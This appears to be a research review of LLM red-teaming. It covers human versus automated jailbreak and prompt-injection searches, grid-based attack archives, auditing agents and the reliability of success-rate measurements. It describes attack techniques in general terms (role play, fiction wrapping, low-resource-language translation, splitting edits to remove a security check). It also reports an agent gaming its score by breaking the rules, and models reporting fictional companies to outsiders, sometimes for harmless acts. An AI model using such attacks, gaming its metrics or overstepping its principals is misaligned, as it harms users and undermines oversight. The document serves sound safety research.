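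Neither competition included an automated team for comparison, but both showed that attacks found by humans can be reused on other models. Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier. A tester who breaks the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of breaking the others with the same attack, but attacks collected from weak models are a poor test of strong ones. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated these figures.

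A few people submitted many of the most useful attacks. One person submitted all 63 versions in the largest family of attacks that worked across models. The versions differed by only a sentence or a few words, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four families also came from one person each. The average success rate of 3% is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled tester can do.

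Zou and colleagues tested how well fixed attacks work by replaying 4,700 selected from the first competition. With one attack per scenario, most models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most failed in nearly all of them, including models that had not been in the competition. Fixed attacks had done very badly against the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied. The competition attacks probably did better because they were recent and varied, and developers had not yet had time to train their models against them.

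### Agents that devise their own attacks

In 2026, researchers began to give AI agents more of the work of inventing attacks. The agents in *Claudini* wrote attack algorithms for models whose weights they could inspect, mostly by combining parts of published methods and then tuning the settings. One successful design went through 46 variations that changed only the settings. The agents' few new ideas were mainly ways to continue a search that had got stuck.

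For comparison, the researchers also ran a standard tuning program called Optuna, giving it 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. Claude beat Optuna's best result within six experiments. The comparison wasn't equal, because Claude was also free to rewrite the algorithms and Optuna was not. Even so, Claude was clearly choosing what to try next rather than varying things blindly, though its work could look like ordinary trial and error at high speed.

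Like the programs in the earlier study, the agents sometimes optimised the wrong thing. Late in one run, Claude made the attack text longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. This improved its score on the request it was practising on but didn't help on new ones. The researchers noticed because they had kept some requests back for testing, a check that craft testers lack when they judge only their own successes.

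In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to get agents to explain their attacks. They complain that existing programs store attacks that worked but not why they worked. If a stored attack later fails, the tester, like someone typing into a public chatbot, can't tell what changed.

Their system divides the work among several agents. Before each attack, one agent writes a hypothesis about a weakness, including the condition it depends on and what evidence would refute it. Another agent designs an attack to test the hypothesis, and a third reads the record of what the target did and decides whether the attack confirmed the hypothesis, refuted it or did neither. One hypothesis was that a coding agent will remove a security check if the attacker splits the request into edits that each look harmless.

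The system keeps a hypothesis for later use only if the agents have confirmed it at least three times, one of the confirmations came from a successful attack, and (confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) is at least 0.6. Three confirmations in four conclusive tests meet that threshold (4/6, or about 0.67), but three in five do not (4/7, or about 0.57). These conditions prevent the system from accepting an explanation on the basis of a single lucky success.

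Mao and colleagues then tested the system on new scenarios, with one attempt at each. It succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. The published attacks that came with the benchmarks averaged 37.0% across the same settings, more than any of the five other methods, and did slightly better than the new system on one of the three benchmarks. The five other methods had also used a different model to search for attacks, which may explain part of their lower success rate.

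An agent called the critic reviewed the work after every ten attacks and looked for gaps, weak hypotheses and attempts to game the score. Without the critic, the success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new scenarios fell by 17.8 percentage points. A red team that counted only its successes during the search would hardly have noticed the critic's absence, even though it was learning much less that it could reuse. Human testers who count only their successes could easily miss the same problem.

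The explanations were also useful for repairs. Mao and colleagues designed fixes that removed the conditions named in the hypotheses, which lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points. The best general-purpose defence lowered it by 14 points less. A model judged whether each hypothesis was confirmed, and it may sometimes have accepted one that was only plausible, but the success of the repairs is good evidence that many of the explanations were at least roughly right.

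Whether agents replace craft or only speed it up depends on the system. Nasr and colleagues built a search program that worked by trial and error, and they noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. The agents in *Claudini* made better choices but depended heavily on published methods. Mao and colleagues' agents also worked by experiment, but their approach departed from the alchemist mindset because they had to predict why an attempt would work before making it.

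### Which tasks suit people and which suit programs

Programs did better in the Crucible logs and people did better in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, but the winning side probably made more attempts in both. On Crucible, programs kept going after most people would have stopped. In the competition, a crowd faced a program that had one run per scenario. The study by Li and colleagues is better evidence that people have an advantage beyond persistence, because people won with far fewer attempts. However, the programs they beat could not hold a conversation, and newer programs can.

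Programs are the better choice when a computer can check success reliably, each attempt takes little time and compute, and somebody already knows roughly what kind of attack might work. For example, they are well suited to replaying old attacks after every update and trying hundreds of small variations on a promising idea. An agent that reads the target's answers can also revise its approach, as a person would, but it still needs a scoring rule that is hard to satisfy without a successful attack.

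People have an advantage when a test requires switching to a very different idea, or when recognising harm takes judgment. Li and colleagues found that automated attacks did particularly poorly on requests involving harassment or bullying. People may also be more useful for studying attackers who have to stay unnoticed. Mulla and colleagues recommend that developers limit the number of requests and watch for the regular timing of automated attacks. These measures would stop a program that needs 614 attempts, but probably not the person on Crucible who solved a challenge in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a game.

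These advantages may not last. The direct comparisons with people date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 studies compared agents only with other programs and published attacks. Newer agents may already match the best individual in the competition, and many of them running in parallel might match the crowd. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people and agents to the same targets and give both the same budget, in money or attempts, which none of these studies did.

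## Experiments on giving testers more structure

Testers who choose their own targets tend to return to weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, so hiring more of them may just produce more of the same attacks. A red team can instead keep the same testers and change only their instructions. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this repetition by giving each tester a specific assignment.

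### Assigning people to parts of the problem

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote a template and had a computer fill it in with random values before each conversation. The instructions specified which rule of a safety policy the tester should get a chatbot to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a group to target, by race, gender or both. The testers chose their own topics but had to commit to one before they began. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations this way, averaging about 16 turns each.

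To compare this with less structured testing, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four collections: their own, an earlier exercise by Anthropic, the DEF CON event, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot did something undesirable. Software sorted the conversations by meaning into 20 themes, which reviewers then named. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts.

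| Share of conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection's three largest themes | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |
| About gender or race bias, racism or demographic hate | 51% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| About advice, software and images, or a chatbot unable to respond | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% |

Weidinger and colleagues claim improved coverage in their abstract, but these figures don't show that the STAR testers covered more ground. The testers' conversations were at least as concentrated as those from the open-ended exercises, though they were concentrated on bias and hate, as the researchers wanted and the instructions had emphasised. In their discussion, Weidinger and colleagues make the more modest claim that open-ended instructions don't provide broader coverage and that their own instructions give more control.

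All three exercises largely missed what users complained about. Some conversations were probably flagged for useless answers rather than harmful ones, and the STAR testers couldn't upload documents, although many users can. The collections also came from different people attacking different systems, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

The random assignments were most clearly useful in the analysis. The researchers found no significant differences between races or between genders taken separately, but the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers using the spreadsheet from the 2022–23 interviews could have missed this, because it listed race and gender as separate attributes. Finding such patterns takes many conversations, because each combination of attributes needs its own set. At 30 conversations per combination, five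 ethnic groups and three genders require 450 conversations, and adding four age bands raises this to 1,800.

The researchers also expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group best, so they had group members carry out half of the attacks on each group. This made no significant difference to how often the attacks succeeded, but annotators from the targeted group were more likely than outsiders to judge that a rule had been broken. They did so in 45% of conversations, while the paper gives the figure for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another.

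Weidinger and colleagues used at most five parameters because people can keep only a limited amount in mind. They acknowledge that such instructions may make it harder for expert testers to use their knowledge, and suggest that experts treat the assignments as starting points.

### Exploratory testing of ordinary software

Software engineers have run the kind of controlled experiment that STAR lacks. They compared exploratory testing, in which the tester relies on creativity and experience, with testing from test cases, which specify the inputs and expected results in advance. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) reports that many practitioners consider the exploratory approach more efficient. The paper repeats an experiment that Itkonen and Mäntylä published with Casper Lassenius in 2007.

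In the 2007 experiment, 79 advanced software engineering students looked for defects in an open-source program that contained both genuine defects and ones the researchers had planted. Each student spent one 90-minute session exploring and another working from test cases. The researchers found no significant difference in how efficiently the two approaches detected defects, or in the type, difficulty or severity of the defects found. Itkonen concluded from a wider set of studies that exploratory testing can be as effective as using test cases, and more efficient in some contexts.

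The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the approaches are equally good, and students may not explore as well as experienced testers. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique by a testing practitioner, finds "some pretty serious problems" in the 2007 study and objects that writers commonly treat exploratory testing as a technique. The boundary between exploratory and test-case-based testing is blurred in practice, since a tester following a test case can notice something odd and pursue it.

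Planting defects gave these researchers an advantage that red teams rarely have, because they knew some of what each student had missed.

### Changing only the instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues studied a smaller change, to the instructions alone, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November 2026. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways the instructions varied. The instructions ranged in length from a single sentence to more than 500 words. One exercise just told people to make the AI "behave badly", while others listed and defined categories of harm.

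Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three types of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version mentioned only physical harm, the next mentioned loss of life, and the most specific mentioned directions for making a particular poison.

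The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the tester and wrote 100 attacks from each set. An existing program called PAIR refined them against five openly available models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 usable results. Another model scored each answer on a ten-point scale, with 6 or more counting as a successful attack.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
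|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of the behaviour sought | without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The effect of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the intermediate level and then rose to 22.7%. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of the broad physical-harm attacks succeeded but only about 5% of the more detailed ones did, perhaps because developers guard most carefully against well-known dangers.

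Instruction length was the strongest of the four predictors. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once Feffer and colleagues adjusted for the other factors. They suggest, but didn't test, that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough.

The type of harm testers looked for affected their success nearly as much as the model they attacked. In the study's statistical model, a typical difference (one standard deviation) between types of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical difference between target models changed them by a factor of 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

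The comparison covers only three types of harm and five models, two of which were versions of the same model. A more varied selection of models might have made the choice of target look more important. Naming a different harm also changes the goal of the test, so a change in the success rate is unsurprising. After the researchers accounted for examples, definitions and the other measured properties, the remaining differences between the five original sets changed the odds by a factor of only 1.16.

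The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain than those for the type of harm and level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately. Whether a set included examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from, so some other feature of those originals may explain the difference.

All the attackers were programs, and a single model judged every answer. Giving a safety-trained model a definition of harm might make it write milder attacks, even if the same definition wouldn't affect a person that way. The main patterns still appeared when the researchers used a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

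The experiment also measured only how often attacks succeeded, and instructions that lower this rate could still help testers find more kinds of failures.

### A search that fills a grid

Programs that search only for successful attacks tend to lose variety. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a search guided by a single harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same family of attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the spread of attacks along with their success rate. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built variety into the search by storing attacks in a grid, called an archive. They adapted this idea from MAP-Elites, a method that evolves many different solutions at once.

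Suppose a grid crosses two types of harm with three styles of attack. Each of its six cells can hold one prompt, which a judge has scored from 0 (the target refused) to 1 (the answer was fully harmful).

| | Role play | Claimed authority | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Violence | 0.3 | empty | 0.1 |

The program picks a stored prompt, such as the successful one for fraud by role play, and a cell to work on, such as violence by claimed authority. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, the target answers it, and the judge scores the answer 0.6. The cell was empty, so the program stores the new prompt. A later attempt scores 0.8 and replaces it. Another scores only 0.7, so the program discards it, even if it exploits a different weakness. After many rounds, all six cells hold prompts that score above 0.8.

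The grid is now full. But suppose the target also gives dangerous medical advice when someone leads up to the question over several messages. The grid has no row for medical advice and no column for conversations, so the program never looks for this failure and has nowhere to store it. With both, the grid would have 12 cells, and the same six prompts would fill only half of them. An unseen-species estimate that used the same six types would not reveal the gap either.

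### What Rainbow Teaming found

Samvelyan and colleagues combined ten types of risk with ten attack styles to make a grid of 100 cells, and ran the search for 2,000 rounds. The program more often chose cells where its current attack was weak. Their judge compared each new answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and picked the more harmful one. They avoided numerical scores here because a program can reach the top of a fixed scale or learn to exploit the scoring.

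GPT-4 rated about 92% of the prompts in the final archives as successful against two Llama models, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse in two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. The grid therefore helped partly because an idea that worked for one type of risk could be adapted to another. A human tester who has to work through unfamiliar categories might benefit in the same way.

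A full archive may still contain little variety. The program normally rejected a rewritten prompt if its wording was too close to the original's, which eliminated about a quarter of the rewrites. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the program reused very similar prompts in different cells. The unfiltered archive could be compressed to about a sixth of its size, compared with about a third for the filtered one, because it contained more repetition. The program also chose the cell before writing the prompt and didn't check afterwards that the result used the intended style.

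The choice of categories can also make a search look more thorough than it is. For a test of cybersecurity risks, Samvelyan and colleagues crossed ten hacking tactics with ten ranges of prompt length, which gave 100 cells but still only ten tactics. An automated judge counted every prompt in the finished archives as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

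Success was much rarer when the goals were specific. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench and allowed four answers to each prompt. The benchmark's own judge classified eight prompts as successful, covering seven behaviours. Another judge, Llama Guard, classified 66 as successful, covering 41. The grid still did better than an existing attack program under both judges, but neither judge's success rate was close to 90%.

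Samvelyan and colleagues also used the attacks to repair a model. They ran 15 searches against Llama 2, then trained it to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the prompts from the other three, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the repaired model, the resulting archive had a success rate of 39%. The held-back prompts were static attacks, found before the repair and not adapted to it, so they made the repair look much more complete than it was. The new search used the same grid, so even the 39% rate is weak evidence about attacks outside it.

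### Later grids

*RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each cell hold several prompts instead of one. It makes 20 rewrites each round and keeps every one that scores at least 0.6 and differs enough from the others. In the small example, it would probably have kept the discarded attack that scored 0.7. Keeping several prompts reduces the risk of losing a second weakness within a cell but doesn't help when a row or column is missing.

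*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's Gemma models using a grid of 288 cells, which combined six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text and eight categories of harm. The starting requests covered only seven of these categories, so one eighth of the grid was apparently empty.

Mitra ran each search three times, changing only the random numbers it used. For copyright, the success rates against Gemma 4 were 3%, 69% and 3%. For cybercrime, the rates against Gemma 2 were 11%, 81% and 50%. In one run, the program stored nothing in one category of harm. The grid determined where the program could search, but chance strongly influenced where it made progress. A red team that ran the search once could have concluded that Gemma 4 had either a severe problem with copyright or no serious one.

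The success criterion also mattered, because a program that fills a grid's cells with harmless answers can make the grid look full of failures. Mitra at first counted any answer that was not a refusal, so all copyright attacks succeeded in every generation. When Mitra revised the paper to count only harmful answers, the average success rate for copyright attacks was between 16% and 34%, depending on the generation.

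*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* describes a search that doesn't need a preset grid of categories. The program groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are, and uses the connections between prompts to decide which ones it may combine. But two prompts with very different wording may exploit the same weakness, so a new species of prompt is not necessarily a new kind of failure. Similarly worded prompts may also exploit different weaknesses.

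### Auditing agents

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that combines human instructions with a much less restricted search. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to investigate. An agent called the auditor then plans a test, plays the user, and invents whatever tools and documents the situation needs. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

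Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In some tests, models that the auditor had placed in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers then changed one factor at a time and found that the models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, or when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some models tried to report a company even for the harmless act of putting sugar in sweets. An auditor that can improvise helps researchers notice such behaviour, and they can then investigate its causes with fixed variations of a scenario.

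The seeds still determine most of what Petri looks for. Anthropic acknowledged that 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual situations, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, including some in which several AI agents might collude. Its developers think of new seeds by reading about real incidents and other safety research and by talking to colleagues. They spend most of their time on this step and encourage ideas that don't seem plausible yet.

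The mix of seeds also affects the average scores. Suppose ten of the original 111 seeds could provoke a certain behaviour, and a model shows it in all ten, for a rate of 9%. If none of the 70 new seeds could provoke it, adding them lowers the rate to 5.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic calls this aspect of the mix "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models with one another rather than interpret the scores on their own.

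More detailed seeds made the tests more realistic but harder to interpret. When a seed was vague, the auditor often invented implausible details, and the target could tell that it was in a test. Anthropic added concrete background to the seeds and introduced a second check that made the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages. For Claude models, the two changes together produced a median reduction of 47% in how often the target mentioned being tested. But the developers had also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models never noticed them. A transcript without misbehaviour could mean that the model had resisted the opportunity or had missed it. A tester who counts the seed as covered in both cases would overstate the coverage.

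Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has now handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines a chosen behaviour in more depth. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can run all or some of them.

### When a list widens the search

*AutoPI* (2026) directly compares a search guided by a list with searches without one. The program looks for prompt injections using a taxonomy of 34 techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones. Against an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques. The best of three other programs succeeded with 22, and the three together succeeded with 28. Six techniques worked only for *AutoPI*, including switching languages and wrapping the attack in fiction.

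Three techniques worked only for the other programs, so *AutoPI* missed weaknesses that were on its own list. The version of *AutoPI* designed for coverage also succeeded less often, in 74% of scenarios on three test suites, compared with 87% for a version designed to succeed as often as possible. The researchers used the same taxonomy to guide the search and to measure its coverage, so finding a kind of attack that the taxonomy left out could not have raised any program's coverage score.

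A list is most likely to widen a search when testers would otherwise concentrate on a few easy attacks, or when it includes things they wouldn't have thought of. DEF CON's participants, for instance, rarely tested for race or gender bias, while STAR's testers had specific instructions to do so. Lists also help when testers can reuse an idea from one category in another, as Rainbow Teaming does.

A list of attack categories narrows the search when working through it uses up the budget, or when people reading the results assume a completed grid means nothing is left to find. This matters more for new systems, because the list's designer has less experience to guide the choice of categories. Role play is now a standard column in these grids, but hobbyists were using fiction to get past chatbots' refusals in 2022, before most of the grids existed.

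A red team can limit the narrowing by letting some testers ignore the list and by adding a category whenever a tester finds something that doesn't fit. Even highly structured exercises can leave some room for this. The STAR testers chose their own topics, and Anthropic asks outside researchers to contribute new seeds to Petri.

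## Whether results can be repeated and compared

Most of the comparisons so far, whether between people and programs or between sets of instructions, rely on attack success rates. These comparisons can go wrong because an attack that worked once may not work again, a whole test may produce a different rate when repeated, or two stable rates may measure different things. Repeating a test can show that its results are unstable, but not that it measures the wrong thing, because a flawed test can produce the same wrong result every time.

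### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Their example was the opening lines of an answer to a request for bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, sent GPT-4 the same request and collected three answers, because its answers varied even at temperature 0. All three opened much like the published one, but none contained anything useful about explosives. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, a shorter account by the same team, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) recall that the original claim had excited them.

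The attack worked again in the sense that GPT-4 did not refuse, but Souly and colleagues did not think that was enough to call it a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and judged the answers in three ways. One judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, translating the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), more than any other attack. Another judge, a language model following Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions, counted only 4 of the 150 as successes (2.7%), fewer than for any other attack. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

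Small models probably handle these languages much worse than GPT-4 does, so this doesn't refute the 43% figure. But anyone who repeated the test with the refusal-phrase judge would probably get a rate near 96% again, and most of the responses counted would still be translations.

### Variation between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often the same request gets a different result. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

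Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. At temperature 1, the share was 13% to 24%. Even at temperature 0, it was 5% to 12%, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Labels were by far the least stable for requests about copyright and the most stable for those about self-harm, perhaps because developers give models clearer guidance on self-harm.

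For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, so someone who tested each of the 876 requests once would get about 66 wrong.

An overall success rate can be much steadier than the individual results behind it. Suppose 100 requests each have an even chance of getting a harmful answer. Two runs will each show around 50 successes, but only about half of the requests that succeed in the first run will succeed again in the second. Someone comparing two models may only need the rate to repeat, but a developer who wants to fix particular failures needs the individual results to repeat.

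The model that judges whether an attack succeeded also adds randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four automated attacks on five models and compared two rules for success. PAIR's success rate was 96% when the judge gave a single verdict per attack prompt, and 80% when it had to return a verdict of "harmful" ten times out of ten. Across their 11 set-ups, the stricter rule lowered the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. With the judge's temperature at 0, both rules gave identical rates, so the difference came entirely from randomness in the judge.

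The paper contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates success rates by up to 54 points, but the detailed results describe a fall of that size, from 86% to 32%, under the ten-verdict rule. A fall is more plausible, because a judge that calls an answer harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. The ten-verdict rate isn't necessarily the true one, because the rule also throws out harmful answers that the judge occasionally calls harmless. The evaluation set had only ten requests, so one changed verdict could move the result of a run by 10 points.

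### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

Even so, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) were able to repeat published success rates fairly closely in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They had AI agents read papers describing 30 attacks, write working versions, and run them under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. The new rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, though overshoots and undershoots largely cancel out in that average. Ignoring direction, the typical gap was 5.7 points, and the largest gaps were 16 points below the published rate and 20 above it.

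The procedure favoured high scores. If an attack fell more than 10 points short, the agents got another chance to repair it, and kept the repair only if it didn't lower the score. Attacks that scored too high got no such repair. Still, the 5.7-point gap is fairly small for such varied methods.

Matching the original conditions also meant using a similar judge where possible, so a reproduced rate can share the original's errors and still be a poor measure of harm. For an attack called DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, Fang and colleagues got 42.0% against GPT-4, almost exactly the published 41.6%. On their three small models, Nguyen and colleagues got 66%, 37% or 0% for the same attack, depending on the judge.

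The agents' work also showed how much the papers leave out. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions the agents wrote from the paper alone with versions they wrote from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For one complicated attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. The code mostly supplied small details such as default settings, output formats and retry rules. Such details seldom appear in papers, as with the length of the thread in the sapphire experiments, but here the original researchers had at least recorded them in their code.

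### When the model changes

The model being tested may also change between tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the name alone doesn't identify which version was tested.

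The same paper describes an earlier study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. They also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without a baseline like this, a tester could easily mistake ordinary randomness for the effect of an update.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) ran the same test on eight releases of models that accept images as well as text. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Fewer refusals don't by themselves mean that a model is less safe, because the newer models may have given safe answers to requests that the older ones turned down.

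*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a family of models than between families. On the ToxiGen test set, the rate of excessive refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes that one snapshot represents a family's safety reasonably well.

That may be true of a model's general tendency to refuse, but it is not reliably true of particular attacks. In Fang and colleagues' tests, TAP, a program that searches through many rewordings of a request, succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o but never against GPT-5.1. Two other attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time against GPT-5.1.

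### What a report needs to contain

To repeat a single finding, other testers need the exact input and a precise description of the target. To repeat a success rate, they also need to know what happened in all the other attempts and how the judge scored them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording most of the items in this table.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact input, with the system prompt and earlier messages | A repeat tests a different input |
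| Model version, date, temperature and other sampling settings | A change in the target looks like an error in the original test |
| Every attempt, the limit on attempts and the rule for stopping | One success in 100 attempts looks like one in one |
| Complete answers | A promising first line passes for a harmful answer |
| The judge's version, instructions and cut-off score | A change of judge looks like a change in safety |
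| The list of requests and how testers chose it | Two rates describe different mixtures of harm |

Informal notes and screenshots rarely contain half of this, and published studies often leave gaps too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

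Publishing a full record of an attack lets others check it, but it also helps the developer block it. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of the GCG attack worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models to resist it. If a published attack fails a year later, the original report may have been wrong, or the developer may have fixed the weakness. A fix is good for users and is usually the reason for reporting a weakness, but it can make the original claim impossible to check.

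Open models largely avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the old version. For closed models, the best substitute is to save the complete answers, which other people can judge again without repeating the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model judges, left out closed models. It notes that providers often change or withdraw them without notice, and reports that submitting harmful text for judgment frequently got the researchers' accounts suspended.

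A complete record also helps attackers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that software for turning papers into working attacks makes misuse easier. A red team can limit this risk by giving the exact prompts only to the developer and a few trusted checkers, while publishing the class of attack, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The public then has to trust the checkers but can still understand what the reported rate means.

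### What a success rate estimates

Even a complete record doesn't make two rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, and doctors use these figures to estimate future patients' chances. If the new treatment's figure were for two years instead, the comparison would be unfair, and recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise without fixing that.

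An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of a probability, which testers have to define first. Chouldechova and colleagues ask them to specify which harmful goals they are interested in and how often each comes up, what the attacker may know and do, and what kind of answer counts as a success. Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal into one verdict. Together, these choices define the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from the specified pool. Testers estimate it with a limited list of requests and an imperfect judge, so the measured rate is approximate.

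Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. They found well-known studies that violated one or the other.

### The best of 392 answers

One of those studies, by Huang and colleagues, introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which varies sampling settings such as temperature and leaves the request unchanged. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to the request.

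For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model then picked the answer that looked most harmful and passed it to the judge. GCG optimised its string for 500 steps and then got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often the top-scoring answer out of 392 is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is. Generation Exploitation might still be the better attack, but these figures can't show it. A fairer test could have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it produced during optimisation.

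Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. They collected 49 answers to every request under each setting. The success rate for single answers stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate when counting only the best of the 49 answers rose with temperature.

Both results are possible because a higher temperature spreads the chance of success over more requests. If one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and with 49 tries each, almost certainly only the first will succeed at least once, for a rate of 50%. If both requests succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but both will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 tries, for a rate of 100%.

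If extra tries alone can raise a success rate this much, a sophisticated jailbreak may add little. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that comparison, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% against this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that most of these jailbreaks worked better than repeating the unmodified request.

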